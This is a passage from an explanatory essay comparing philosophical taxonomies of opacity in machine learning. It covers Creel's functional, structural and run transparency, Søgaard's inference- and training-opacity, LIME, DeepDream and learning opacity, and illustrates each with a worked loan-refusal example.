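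These representations are *implicit*, meaning that someone has to transform them or draw inferences from them to find out what they refer to, often without knowing how. They are also *distributed*, meaning that many units in a network can jointly represent one thing, such as a missed payment, and each of those units can help represent other things. In most scientific models, and in the points table, one element stands for one thing, such as the payment record. Humphreys and Alvarado asked in 2017 whether some representations of this kind might be "permanently unknowable".

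Weinberg's mountain of tape posed much the same difficulty, which is close to what Mann and colleagues call a foreign representation. For instance, the language model might have combined the missed payment with something that has no name in English.

Ratti thinks that Humphreys exaggerates how far this pushes people out of science. Opacity prevents cancer biologists from turning a large machine learning model into an account of how a tumour develops, but they can still use the model to sort tumours into types and compare the result with clinical and laboratory measurements. Like Kroll, Ratti also stresses the human choices that go into building a system. But he warns that scientists who adopt such tools tend to favour the aims the tools serve, such as prediction, over explanation. A lender could likewise come to believe that it owes applicants nothing more than an accurate ranking.

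### Opaque for ever, or only so far?

To decide whether a trained network is essentially opaque to humans or opaque only until somebody works it out, the philosopher Kathleen Creel would first ask whether the question concerns the algorithm, the code or one particular run, because she finds a single notion of opacity too coarse. In Humphreys' terms, the answer depends on which elements of the network are relevant. If every multiplication is relevant, a large network is essentially opaque, and no discovery about it will change that, because working through them all would take a person 2,200 years.

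Humphreys writes that if mathematicians found an exact solution to equations that now require a simulation, the opacity of the relation between the model and its application would disappear. This is hard to reconcile with calling that opacity "essential", since human nature would not have changed. He probably means that still no one could grasp the old computation, but its steps would no longer be relevant because scientists could reach the result by a method they can follow.

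Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope to find something comparable inside networks: a description that has few enough parts for a person to follow and is still true of how the network computes its output. Suppose a few dozen causal steps produced the refusal, including one that registered the missed payment and another that weighed it against the card balance. If those are the relevant elements, the network is opaque only in the weak sense, because nobody knows them yet. If every accurate description is too long to follow or has parts that stand for things humans can't grasp, the network is essentially opaque. Humphreys' definitions don't determine which is true, because that depends on what networks are like inside.

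Someone has to decide what question an explanation should answer before judging it. Otherwise, researchers could count as relevant only the elements they have already found. Beisbart similarly points out that a process doesn't become transparent to people merely because they don't care about its elements. If the applicant wants to know whether the false record of a missed payment caused the refusal, the relevant elements are those through which that entry affected the decision. An explanation that omits an important one leaves the refusal partly opaque, however easy it is to read.

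## Which level is hidden: the algorithm, the code or the particular run?

A person can know a program's algorithm well but know little about its code or any particular run. *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) therefore distinguishes three kinds of transparency.

*Functional transparency* is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn its input into an output. *Structural transparency* is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. This takes more than being able to read the code, since someone may follow every line without seeing how the lines work together. *Run transparency* is knowing how the program ran on one occasion, including the hardware and input data it used.

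The algorithm and the code need separate entries because programmers can write one algorithm in many ways. The points lender could put its table into a spreadsheet or into a COBOL program. Both would follow the same rules, but a person who understood the spreadsheet might not understand the COBOL.

Creel is interested in the opacity that skilled people face even when they have access. She therefore sets aside systems that a company or government conceals, and information that its recipients lack the skill to read. In Burrell's terms, she is subdividing the opacity that comes from scale. But secrecy can also differ from level to level. For example, a lender that publishes its rules but refuses to show applicants their files has disclosed the algorithm and kept the run secret.

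Creel's division draws partly on the vision scientist David Marr, who held that scientists must understand an information-processing system at three levels: what it computes and why, which representations and algorithm it uses, and what hardware carries them out. Creel compares functional transparency to Marr's level of the algorithm and run transparency to his level of the hardware. She names no counterpart for structural transparency, and she omits Marr's top level. Zednik, who also builds on Marr, keeps the questions of what a program does and why. An applicant who asks why one missed payment should count against a borrower at all is asking such a question, and none of Creel's three kinds of knowledge would answer it.

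Humphreys suggested that where opacity is unavoidable, scientists should stop insisting on transparency and improve their models by trial and error. Creel replies that transparency helps them explain their results and find *artefacts*, by which she means behaviour that a system's designers neither expected nor wanted. At the Large Hadron Collider, physicists keep about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions they detect each second. When colleagues considered letting deep learning choose which collisions to keep, some called the idea "a nightmare", because nobody could reconstruct why the system had thrown a collision away.

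### Patches, silent errors and flipped bits

Climate scientists assemble their models from smaller models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation. Each addition forces them to adjust the rest, often with a *kludge*, a local fix that makes the model work but has no basis in theory. Creel takes this example from the philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg. A scientist can justify a change to the cloud module by saying that it represents raindrops better, but the only justification for a kludge is that the model failed without it. After years of such fixes, the model may appear to follow a tidy algorithm even though the fixes have changed what it computes. Creel classes this as a loss of functional transparency.

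The same loss can occur when nobody writes the program. In genetic programming, a computer tests many programs on a task, recombines and randomly alters the most successful ones, and repeats the process for many rounds. The final program may be so long and unintuitive that people know only the general class of algorithm it belongs to.

Structural opacity often comes from ready-made functions whose workings the programmer never sees. Such a function may accept the wrong kind of data and return a number without warning, and the programmer will then search their own code for a mistake that isn't there. Creel's example is the Dark Energy Survey, which maps galaxies to study the expansion of the universe. Its scientists implemented the same model with two standard cosmology packages, CLASS and CAMB, and found coding errors when they compared the results.

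*Dark Energy Survey Year 1 Results* (Krause, Eifler and colleagues, 2017) gives a fuller account. The survey team built two independent pipelines, one calling CLASS and the other CAMB. To find where the pipelines disagreed, the team compared intermediate results, such as distances, and varied 27 parameters one at a time. The first few rounds exposed coding errors, and later rounds required the team to check numerical details such as the accuracy of integration. Creel writes as if the errors were in the packages, but Krause and colleagues don't say so, and the errors could equally have been in the pipelines' own code. Her point still holds, because the scientists knew exactly which model they wanted to implement and still overlooked errors in the code until a second program produced different numbers.

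Creel's example of run opacity is balloon-borne telescopes that measure faint radiation from the early universe. Cosmic rays can flip the *bits*, the ones and zeros in which a telescope stores its data. The result of that flight will then be wrong even if the algorithm and the code are faultless, so experimenters use special hardware that resists flips and repairs those that occur.

Her other example is risk scores like those COMPAS produces, which often rely on the number of earlier arrests. If the police are more likely to arrest people of one race for the same crime, the arrest counts carry that bias into the scores. Creel argues that nobody could discover this from the algorithm or the code, because it depends on how people collected the data.

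That is true, but the case fits run transparency less well than the cosmic rays do. A flipped bit spoils a single run, whereas skewed arrest data distort scores in many runs. And a complete record of one defendant's run might show four earlier arrests without showing how many the police would have made if they treated everyone alike. An applicant with a false entry in the file needs to know both which data went into the run and where the data came from.

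### Following every step without finding the algorithm

Humphreys called simulations opaque partly because they run too fast for people to follow. Creel thinks speed is irrelevant. Even a trivial sum runs too fast for anyone to watch, but a programmer can examine the code and the log afterwards. Creel sees size as the real obstacle, because checking a long program by hand could take more than a lifetime.

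A longer life wouldn't solve the problem either. Someone can always trace the path a computer took, and most modern code is already divided into named functions that each do one job. If breaking a process into steps made it transparent, hardly any program would be opaque. Like Beisbart's imagined scientist Susan, a person who traces the steps may still not understand how they interact. The tree lender's engineers could trace the file through every tree and never notice the general rule that a missed payment counts for more when the card balance is high. Creel concludes, against Humphreys, that one kind of transparency does not guarantee the other.

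Humphreys can partly answer the objection, because he required that people find each step acceptable both alone and in combination with the others, and anyone who had properly judged the combination would presumably understand the interactions. But he also wrote that a process would become transparent if it were slowed down enough for a human to examine each step, and the objection succeeds against that claim.

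### One path and the whole system

Creel also argues that understanding how a program handles one input isn't the same as understanding the program. This argument applies to Humphreys and to *simulatability*, a standard that Lipton (2016) proposed for machine learning in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A model meets the standard if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but thinks human limits keep the range of disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. He also points out that no type of model passes automatically, since a compact neural network may be easier to work through than a very deep decision tree or a linear formula with thousands of inputs.

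Creel prefers this account to Humphreys' because it sets a time limit and counts calculations instead of lines of code. But some paths through a program are much easier to follow than others. If the only path anyone could follow were the one on which the program rejects a badly formatted file and prints an error message, it would be odd to call the whole program transparent.

Creel argues against requiring people to be able to follow every possible path, because the possible inputs are endless and a person could be sure of having covered all the paths only with a map of the program's parts and how they interact. Someone with such a map would already have structural transparency and wouldn't need to follow every path.

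Lipton suggests that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction, because a decision tree can grow very large while each path through it stays short. Each of the tree lender's 400 trees can contain up to 63 different questions, but only six apply to any one file, since each answer determines the next question. Scoring one applicant takes 2,400 questions, while the whole model may contain 25,200. Researchers still require both kinds of simulatability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts a model as simulatable if a human can reasonably inspect all of it at once and calculate its output, and limits the depth of its decision trees for that reason.

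A scientist who relies on a simulation for many predictions has good reason to want to understand the whole system, while an applicant cares mainly about the path their own file took through it. But anyone who wants to know what would have changed the decision also has to learn about some neighbouring paths, such as the one the file would have taken with a clean payment record.

### One refusal, three possible faults

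Creel holds that each of her three kinds of transparency can exist without the others. The points lender is a good test of this claim because its table gives complete functional transparency to anyone who reads it. But the table is the same for every applicant, so studying it cannot reveal the false missed payment in this one file, and somebody has to look at the run to find it.

A fault at another level could also have produced the same total. In each row of this table, the applicant paid on time but receives 10 points instead of 45, so the score is 595.

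| Level | Fault | How someone could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The rules treat a payment as missed if the bank took a week to process it | Reading the published rules |
| Code | The program treats a blank entry as a missed payment | Studying the code, or redoing the sum by hand |
| Run | The file lists a missed payment that never happened | Comparing this file with bank statements |

A person can also know the run without knowing the algorithm. An applicant who sees the file but not the table can spot the false entry without knowing that it lost them 35 points. Only a person with both documents can work out that the error caused the refusal. So Creel is right that the three kinds are separable, but answering one question about a decision may require two of them. She accepts that having all three gives a better understanding than having one.

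She makes a similar point against Lenhard and Winsberg, who call a model transparent when scientists can tell how much each part contributes to its successes and failures. The economist Ray Fair's model of American elections predicts that the party in power will win if the economy is strong. People know which component makes its predictions succeed, yet later writers found the theory unsatisfying because it didn't explain how a strong economy produces votes. A lender might likewise know that payment records account for most of its model's accuracy but not know why.

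### LIME: a simple rule for the neighbourhood of one case

Creel tests her division on two tools that computer scientists built to make models less opaque. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which explains one prediction of any model without opening the model up. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for example by deleting random words from a text, and runs the model on each copy. It then looks for a simple weighted sum, g, that imitates the model, f, near the original input. To do so, it makes this quantity as small as possible:

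Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

Here z stands for each altered copy in turn, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, so errors on those copies count more. Capping the number of items in the sum keeps the explanation short. If a model diagnoses flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

Such lists can expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted online messages by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words like "Posting", which had nothing to do with either subject but appeared almost only in the training examples about atheism.

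Creel counts LIME as a partial form of functional transparency, since it gives doctors the part of the decision rule that matters for one patient in terms they can use. She grants it no structural or run transparency, because the diagnostic system never builds the short weighted list that LIME produces. She calls that list an "ersatz explanation" wrapped around the way the program really works. Lipton is stricter and classes LIME as a *post-hoc* explanation, not a form of transparency. He thinks such explanations may be useful but often don't show how a model works. Their disagreement is about whether a roughly correct description of what a model does near one input counts as knowing part of its algorithm.

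Suppose the tree lender's scores match those of the points lender except when an applicant has both a clean record and a low card balance. In that case the trees give 630, because a missed payment lowers the score by 35 points when the balance is high but only 10 when it is low. A weighted sum can't express this because it must give a clean record the same value whatever the balance. The last column shows the weighted sum's best fit to the four scores, counting all four equally for simplicity.

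| Payment record | Card balance | Score from the trees | Score from the simple sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment | High | 595 | 601.25 |
| Clean | High | 630 | 623.75 |
| Missed payment | Low | 620 | 613.75 |
| Clean | Low | 630 | 636.25 |

The simple sum correctly identifies the payment record as the more important of the two. But it implies that an applicant who only paid down the card would stay below 620, when the lender would actually approve the loan. Giving closer cases more weight, as LIME does, would reduce this error but not remove it. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that where a model is highly non-linear even near the input, there may be no faithful explanation of this kind.

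They consider LIME fairly robust to the random choice of altered copies, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that this sampling is a source of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook. Creel later became more guarded about lists of important inputs. Her dissertation, *Opening the Black Box* (2021), argues that highlighting the most influential parts of an input misleads people unless they also learn why the other parts don't matter and why small changes don't change the output.

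### DeepDream: does a picture from noise describe a run?

The other tool began when Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, tried to see what a trained image classifier uses to recognise an object. They started with an image of random noise and gradually changed it towards what the network classified as, say, a banana, while keeping neighbouring pixels correlated as they are in photographs. When they tried this with dumbbells, the images showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018), the team later released the code as DeepDream.

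Creel notes that treating the arms as an artefact was a choice. People make dumbbells to be lifted, so a lifting arm could reasonably belong to the concept, but the Google researchers judged the network against their own firm idea of what a dumbbell is. She classifies the tool as increasing run transparency, because the researchers learned something from the images about the training photographs that they would probably have missed.

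This verdict is hard to reconcile with her definition. Run transparency concerns a program on a particular occasion with its actual data, and nobody had given the network a photograph to classify. The images show that arms make the trained network more likely to output "dumbbell" whenever it runs. Knowing part of a general rule like this sounds like functional transparency. *Feature Visualization* (2017) similarly describes the technique as showing what a network, or part of one, responds to, and treats *attribution* as a separate line of research.

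On a more charitable reading, the dumbbells do reveal something about a run. Creel points out in a footnote that machine learning involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns. Training is a run of the first, with the photographs as input and the weights as output. The evidence about that run is indirect, so Mordvintsev and his colleagues could only guess that photographs of dumbbells without arms were missing, and they would have had to look through the training set to be sure. The technique gives partial functional transparency about the trained network and a clue about its training.

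The ambiguity matters for loans, because "the data were wrong" can refer to either run. A missed payment falsely recorded in this applicant's file is an error in the input to the lender's decision. The same error in thousands of old files is in the input to training, and could make the model treat missed payments wrongly for everybody, including people whose own files are accurate. LIME might draw attention to the applicant's payment record, but couldn't show that the entry was false.

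### What is the code of a neural network?

A *perceptron* is a simple neural network from 1958 that adds up weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a lender uses one with two inputs, a missed payment and a high card balance, each of which is 1 if the applicant has that problem and 0 otherwise. Both weights are 1, and an output of 1 means refusal. With a threshold of 1.5, the perceptron refuses only people who have both problems. With a threshold of 0.5, it refuses anyone who has either. The program that adds and compares is identical in both cases, so the lending rule depends entirely on the weights and threshold, and here anyone can read the rule from them.

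Deep networks have many units of several kinds, arranged in many layers. An expert with the weights and the input could still trace how every unit responds to a new case, at least in a smaller network. Creel grants that this is one sense of knowing how the code carries out the algorithm. But the expert would not know how much each unit contributed, why the network gets the answer right, or why another network sorts the same cases differently. She concludes that people lack functional transparency, because they understand the algorithm that trained the network but not the one it learned. Zednik argues that knowing what such a network has learned to represent would explain its behaviour better than knowing its weights does.

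It is therefore unclear what structural transparency would mean for the language-model lender. If the code is the text that programmers wrote, the lender's engineers may already understand it completely, but the same text would also run with different weights that approved the loan. If the code is the weights, nobody wrote it, it has no named functions, and explaining how it implements the algorithm requires identifying that algorithm. One could also treat the weights as data that the program reads, which would make them part of the run even though they are the same for every applicant.

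Creel's definitions don't settle the choice, because they work best when programmers decide on an algorithm and then write code to carry it out. A neural network's developers get the weights first, and anyone who wants to know the algorithm has to look for it afterwards.

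## What exactly is unknown about a trained neural network, and do the taxonomies agree?

An expert who has every weight of the lender's language model may still be unable to explain why this applicant's file leads to a refusal, or how training produced these weights rather than others. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (Søgaard, 2024) treats these as separate problems with separate causes.

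A network is *inference-opaque* when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* when they cannot say how, in general, its training data produced its parameters. A doctor who explains a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the X-ray gives something like the first kind of explanation, and one who says that the patient's symptoms match those of earlier cancer patients gives something like the second. Both definitions of opacity concern general explanations, so tracing one refusal of credit to a missed payment would not be enough to make the network transparent.

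### Adding one property at a time

Søgaard considers five properties that writers have blamed for opacity. Neural networks are large, continuous (their internal values can vary smoothly), and nonlinear (an output need not change in proportion to an input). They are also "instrumental", because nobody has given their internal parameters a meaning. Finally, training adjusts their weights incrementally, after each small batch of examples.

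Søgaard tests whether a property makes models opaque by adding only that property to a model that people already understand and asking whether the model has become opaque. Removing one property from a neural network would be a poor test, since the others might keep it opaque. He starts with a small decision tree and a small *naive Bayes* classifier. The classifier estimates from past examples how common each word is in, say, good and bad film reviews, and combines the estimates as if the words were independent.

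To test the effect of size, he makes the naive Bayes classifier and the reviews larger. A 50-word review might contain four positive words and two negative ones, and a reader can see why the classifier calls it positive. At 100 words, eight positive words against four negative ones is still a usable explanation. At 10,000 words the same proportions give 800 against 400, and nobody can keep that many words in mind. Only the number of parts has changed, so size alone can make a model inference-opaque. The model is still training-transparent, because each parameter summarises a simple count. Anyone with the training reviews can work out how often "excellent" appeared in the positive ones.

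His verdicts on whether each property is enough to cause opacity by itself are as follows.

| Property | Enough for inference-opacity? | Enough for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Parameters without defined meaning | No | No |
| Incremental training | No | Yes, unless the method guarantees the same result in any order |

Continuity fails the test because naive Bayes models use continuous probabilities, and small ones are easy to understand. Nonlinearity fails too, because small decision trees are nonlinear and equally easy to understand. Many networks get their nonlinearity from functions that follow one straight line up to a threshold and another beyond it, as simple tax systems do. A reader can follow two of these in a row by working through three cases. A long chain is harder to follow, but Søgaard attributes the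 difficulty to its length, which is again a matter of size.

He treats internal parameters similarly. In his view, a hidden unit that combines two inputs is no more mysterious than "mass", which physicists use as shorthand for volume times density. If a unit combines hundreds of inputs in a complicated way, it is hard to understand because of the number of inputs.

A hypothetical perceptron with two weights, one for a missed payment and one for a high card balance, shows how incremental training can cause opacity. It refuses a loan applicant when the weights for that applicant's problems add up to more than 0. Both weights start at 0. Whenever the perceptron would have accepted a past borrower who defaulted, the training procedure adds 1 to the weight for each problem that borrower had. There are only two past borrowers, who both defaulted. Each had missed a payment, and one also had a high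 card balance.

| Order of the training examples | Weight for missed payment | Weight for high balance | New applicant with only a high balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment only, then both problems | 1 | 0 | Accepted |
| Both problems, then missed payment only | 1 | 1 | Refused |

In each case, the first borrower changes the weights. The perceptron then classifies both borrowers correctly, and training stops. Anyone can read the resulting rule. But an applicant who asks why a high balance leads to refusal would need to know which borrower came first, and the lender may not have recorded that.

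Training history doesn't affect inference-opacity. Networks usually start with random weights, so a network could, by extraordinary chance, start with the same weights that another network reached through training. Søgaard points out that the two would be equally hard to understand, even though one had never been trained on any data.

One objection is that neural networks have all five properties at once. Søgaard replies that some networks lack nonlinear functions or continuous weights, and that other methods are large, instrumental and incremental but aren't known for being opaque. He also knows of no small model that is inference-opaque, though he doesn't claim to have proved that size is the only sufficient cause.

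His test is good evidence that size is enough to cause opacity, but it doesn't rule out that meaningless parameters add to it. A property that can't make a small model opaque by itself might still make a large one more opaque. If two models had equally many parts, but only one had parts that corresponded to things like income and missed payments, people would probably find that one easier to understand.

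### Shorter explanations and less faithful ones

If size causes inference-opacity, making a network linear or replacing its continuous values with discrete ones will not be enough to explain it. Søgaard concludes that explainability researchers should look for summaries with far fewer parameters. He compares this to summarising *The Lord of the Rings* on one page, or on half a page, where every cut in length loses detail. A good summary of a network makes the following quantity small:

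disagreement with the network + λ × size of the summary,

where λ is a number that sets how much the reader values brevity.

Some methods can remove 95% of a network's parameters with little loss of performance, but that still leaves 50,000 out of a million, or 350 million in a language model with seven billion. *Saliency maps* are much simpler and give each input a single number for its importance. They are easy to read, but Søgaard cites research that found existing versions unreliable. The simple weighted sum in the tree lender example was also unreliable, since it wrongly predicted that the applicant would not get a loan after paying down the card.

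Training-opacity is harder to reduce because an explanation needs the complete training history. For a network with n parameters that has seen m batches of data, Søgaard estimates that a summary must cover at least m × n² interactions. With a million parameters and a million batches, that is 10¹⁸ interactions. Predicting the final weights from 50 general characteristics of the data set would need only 50 million numbers, but it would leave out the training history.

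Søgaard also compares networks with people. A doctor who has happened to see sleep apnoea only in patients with bushy eyebrows may diagnose it partly from eyebrows without realising, and nobody can print out her reasoning. He thinks networks are less opaque than people in this respect. That is a fair reply to someone who wants loan officers to make the decisions again, but lenders could also use the points table, which is more transparent than either.

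### What the network learned and how it learned it

Søgaard describes his division as loosely related to one that the philosopher Florian Boge proposed in 2022. Boge distinguishes *how-opacity*, not knowing how a network changes in response to data during training, from *what-opacity*, not knowing what it learned, meaning which patterns in the data account for its success.

Boge takes one of his examples from particle physics. Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014) trained several kinds of model to recognise simulated collisions that had produced a new particle. Physicists usually help such models by calculating informative quantities for them, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. Most of the models did much worse without this help, but the deep network did almost as well without it. The researchers concluded that the network had extracted the same information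 without being given those quantities. A network given a borrower's income and debts separately might likewise come to use something like the ratio between them, though nobody specified it.

Boge compares research on each kind of opacity to show that the two are independent. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) measured how much information a network's hidden layers held about the input and the correct answer during training. In their tests, the layers first gained information about the answer and then lost redundant information about the input. They used arbitrary patterns of dots as data because they were studying how learning proceeds.

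Chang, Cohen and Ostdiek (2018) instead asked what information a network relied on to detect a hypothetical particle. They adjusted the data so that one physical quantity no longer carried any information, then measured how much worse the network did. In one version of the problem, the network failed once they removed information about mass. In the other, it was reduced to guessing only after they also removed a quantity related to the angles at which particles emerged. This didn't require following the weights during training. A lender could run the same kind of test by removing the information in payment records from its data on old loans and measuring how far its model's accuracy fell.

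These studies show that researchers can study what a network learned without studying how it learned it. But Chang and his colleagues knew which quantities to remove because they used simulated data that physicists already understood. Boge worries about discoveries for which scientists don't yet have the right concepts. A network might find a real and useful pattern that nobody can name, so nobody would think to test for it.

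Boge believes that what-opacity is unique to deep networks. Designers of a simulation start with ideas about what they are simulating, whereas a network's internal parameters are never assigned a meaning. Søgaard doubts that what-opacity is unique to deep networks, or at least thinks that if it is, it must differ subtly from inference-opacity, which experts also attribute to other learning methods. Humphreys' term "representational opacity" covers both.

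### Does the pattern exist outside the model?

Even if everyone knew that the lender's model had learned to treat a missed payment as a sign of future default, they might still not know whether missed payments actually predict default. Sullivan (2019), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that such doubt limits what scientists can learn from a model more than the model's complexity does. She calls this *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence for the link between a model and what it is supposed to be about.

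One of her examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which black and white pieces move around a board. Neighbourhoods become segregated even if each piece has only a mild preference for neighbours of its own colour. Someone can learn from this model without knowing whether a researcher ran it on a computer, or in which programming language. They do need evidence about whether real people move house for similar reasons.

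Critics reply that Sullivan's claim fails if understanding means being able to explain the phenomenon. In Schelling's case, people can look for evidence of the rule the pieces follow because they know what the rule is, and they couldn't do this for a rule they hadn't identified. This objection is strong against anyone who thinks a network's workings never matter, but Sullivan accepts that scientists need to know which high-level patterns a model relies on, and denies only that they need the lower-level details. The wider dispute continues, and in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* Beisbart tries to settle when deep networks can give people explanatory understanding of the world.

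The amount of evidence needed depends partly on how much harm a mistake would do. *Inductive risk* is the risk of harm from accepting a false claim. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* argues that when this risk is greater, a model needs both stronger outside evidence and more transparency about its inferences. By that standard, a lender needs better evidence for a rule that denies people loans than for one that chooses which advertisement they see.

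### Access, link and meaning

Facchini and Termine distinguish three main forms of opacity. They think Burrell and Creel both focus too much on how a system works inside and too little on what people in other fields want from it.

*Access opacity* is limited access to the elements that explain a system's behaviour. It can affect the training data, the procedure that learns from them, or the finished model. Training data may be secret, too varied to check, or drawn from an open environment such as the web, where nobody can later establish what influenced the system. Engineers may also have converted the data into a numerical format that they can't convert back. For the learning procedure and the model, Facchini and Termine use five levels of description, from the tasks a system performs down to its physical execution. A biologist who wants to predict cancer may need only the most general level,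 while a computer scientist checking the system may need all five.

*Link opacity* arises when a model doesn't give scientists enough information about the phenomenon it predicts, whether about its causes, the mechanism that produces it or the laws that govern it. In lending, it is easy to overlook that the causes are missing. Rerunning the model on an applicant's file with a clean payment record substituted shows how the record affected the score, but not whether missing a payment makes people default. Losing a job might cause both, in which case a borrower who forgot one bill while earning a steady salary could be a good risk.

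Facchini and Termine hold that machine learning systems cannot overcome link opacity by themselves, because they lack the imagination to form hypotheses that go beyond observed data. This claim concerns what systems could do at the time, and the taxonomy doesn't depend on it.

*Semantic opacity* arises when people can't give meaning to the information a model stores (*content opacity*) or to the steps by which it uses that information (*inferential opacity*). A system of written rules stores sentences, such as "the applicant missed a payment", whose terms refer to things. A neural network's weights have no such standard interpretation.

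These three forms are supposed to be logically independent, meaning that none is necessary or sufficient for another. Yet Facchini and Termine write that semantic opacity causes link opacity whenever people can't interpret the parts of the model that matter for understanding the phenomenon. The two statements are compatible because the uninterpretable parts don't always matter. But when they do, someone who wants to learn about borrowers from the model must interpret it first.

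### Full access to training and still no understanding

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) argue that a complete record of training would not remove training-opacity, at least for the questions that interest researchers. Developers already have the code, the data, the settings and an exact rule for changing the weights, but they often can't explain why training succeeds, stalls or suddenly improves. Stein and Raidl call this *learning opacity* and trace it to three properties that training shares with complex natural systems such as the weather.

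Complex systems often depend sensitively on their starting point. Biologists model a population with the equation

xₙ₊₁ = r xₙ (1 − xₙ),

where xₙ is its size in generation n, on a scale from 0 to 1, and r is its growth rate. If r is 4, a population that starts at 0.51 reaches about 0.530 after ten generations. One that starts at 0.52 reaches about 0.996. In neural networks, what matters most is the range of random numbers from which developers draw the initial weights. Stein and Raidl cite experiments in which a network learned its task with one such range and failed with another, and others in which the choice changed the error rate by up to 12 percentage points. They acknowledge that whether this counts as sensitivity to a *small* change is partly a matter of judgement.

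Training also involves feedback. For one example at a time, the usual rule for changing a weight wᵢ is

new wᵢ = old wᵢ − ε × ∂L/∂wᵢ.

L measures the network's error on the example, ∂L/∂wᵢ is how steeply the error rises as wᵢ increases, and ε sets the size of the step. The slope depends on all the current weights, so changing one weight affects the next change to the others. Researchers have struggled to find a manageable theory of how the weights of realistic networks develop. Instead, they generalise from experiments, so they face the usual problems of statistics, including biased experiments and findings that others can't reproduce.

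Finally, training is sensitive to the data and their order. Stein and Raidl describe an experiment in which researchers altered a single training image so slightly that people couldn't see the difference. The retrained network changed its answer for 16 of 30 test images, which no one could have predicted by looking at the altered image.

Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity doesn't come from a lack of access or from people's cognitive limits, and that some of it may be irreducible, because removing the properties that cause it would change how networks learn. They are right about access. Their claim about cognitive limits is less convincing, because they define understanding partly as the ability to anticipate results without exact calculation, and a being better at anticipating than we are might have that ability. They also suggest that researchers could describe training more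 coarsely, as scientists do with other complex systems, so the opacity may be irreducible only at the finest level of detail.

### The taxonomies side by side

The taxonomies share the word "opacity" but classify different things. Some classify its causes, while others classify the people who face it, the levels of a system or the parts of learning.

| Author | What is being divided | Kinds | Can people remove the barrier? |
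|---|---|---|---|
| Burrell | Cause of the barrier | Secrecy, technical illiteracy, scale | Secrecy and illiteracy, yes; scale, not by publishing code or teaching people to read it |
| Mann and colleagues | Cause of the barrier | Eight sources in three groups: architectural, analytical, socio-technical | Often, with a remedy for each source; probably not dependence on other experts |
| Zednik | Person facing the barrier | What operators, decision-makers, examiners, engineers and applicants each need to know | Often, by answering each person's own question |
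| Humphreys | Person facing the barrier, by what that person could come to know | Epistemic, essential epistemic | Epistemic opacity can be; essential opacity cannot, given that person's nature |
| Creel | Level of the system | Functional, structural, run | Often in part, with different methods for each level |
| Søgaard | Part of learning: the trained network or its training | Inference-opacity, training-opacity | Inference-opacity in part, at a cost in accuracy; training-opacity with much more difficulty |
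| Boge | Part of learning: the result or the process | What-opacity, how-opacity | Each separately, but what-opacity may require new concepts |
| Sullivan | None of these; the concern is the link between model and world | Link uncertainty | Yes, with evidence from outside the model |
| Facchini and Termine | What a person wants to understand | Access, link, semantic | Depends on the form; data alone do not remove link opacity |
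| Stein and Raidl | Part of learning: the training process, by cause | Learning opacity from starting weights, feedback and data | Perhaps not entirely |

Taxonomies that classify different things usually cross-cut one another, so a single system can have a place in each. If the points lender locked its table in a safe, the system would be opaque in Burrell's terms because of secrecy, although its algorithm is so simple that one page would give Creel's functional transparency. A language model whose developer publishes all the weights is the reverse case, since nobody is hiding it but its algorithm is still unknown. Both taxonomies are right about both systems. Doboszewski and Elder also make a distinction that depends on the person. They distinguish opacity that affects only some users of an algorithm from opacity caused by complex computation, which they say affects all users equally.

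Other divisions fit inside one another. Facchini and Termine turn Burrell's three forms into causes of access opacity and extend Creel's levels. Søgaard places both inference-opacity and training-opacity within Creel's functional opacity, because both concern an algorithm rather than its code or hardware. This works well for inference-opacity but is less clear for training-opacity, which he traces to the order in which examples arrived. That order is specific to one run of the training program, as the two perceptrons show, so knowing it looks more like run transparency. Boge likewise allows that how-opacity may concern all three of Creel's levels.

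Similar terms can also mean different things. Stein and Raidl contrast learning opacity with "prediction opacity", which sounds like inference-opacity but means not knowing which real-world patterns a network has encoded. This is closer to Boge's what-opacity. In a loan case, it also raises Sullivan's question of whether the pattern is real.

The taxonomies disagree about whether foreign representations make a network opaque independently of its complexity. Mann and colleagues list them as a separate source of opacity, while Søgaard thinks that meaningless parameters become a problem only when there are too many of them to follow. If Søgaard is right, a sufficiently short description of a network should make it understandable, but on Mann and colleagues' view such a description might still fail because its terms stand for nothing that people recognise.

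Authors also disagree about whether neural networks are opaque in a way that other systems are not. Boge says what-opacity is unique to them, while Søgaard sees nothing unique about their opacity. *Deep opacity and AI* takes an intermediate position, that black-box opacity is specific to machine learning in general, and considers it hard to relieve.

The disagreement about removing opacity is smaller than it appears in the last column. Creel and Burrell can both be right, because a tool may improve access to a level of a system that publication alone would leave opaque. According to *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, Creel says such tools can make models transparent enough for the purposes researchers often have, which is a lower standard than complete transparency.

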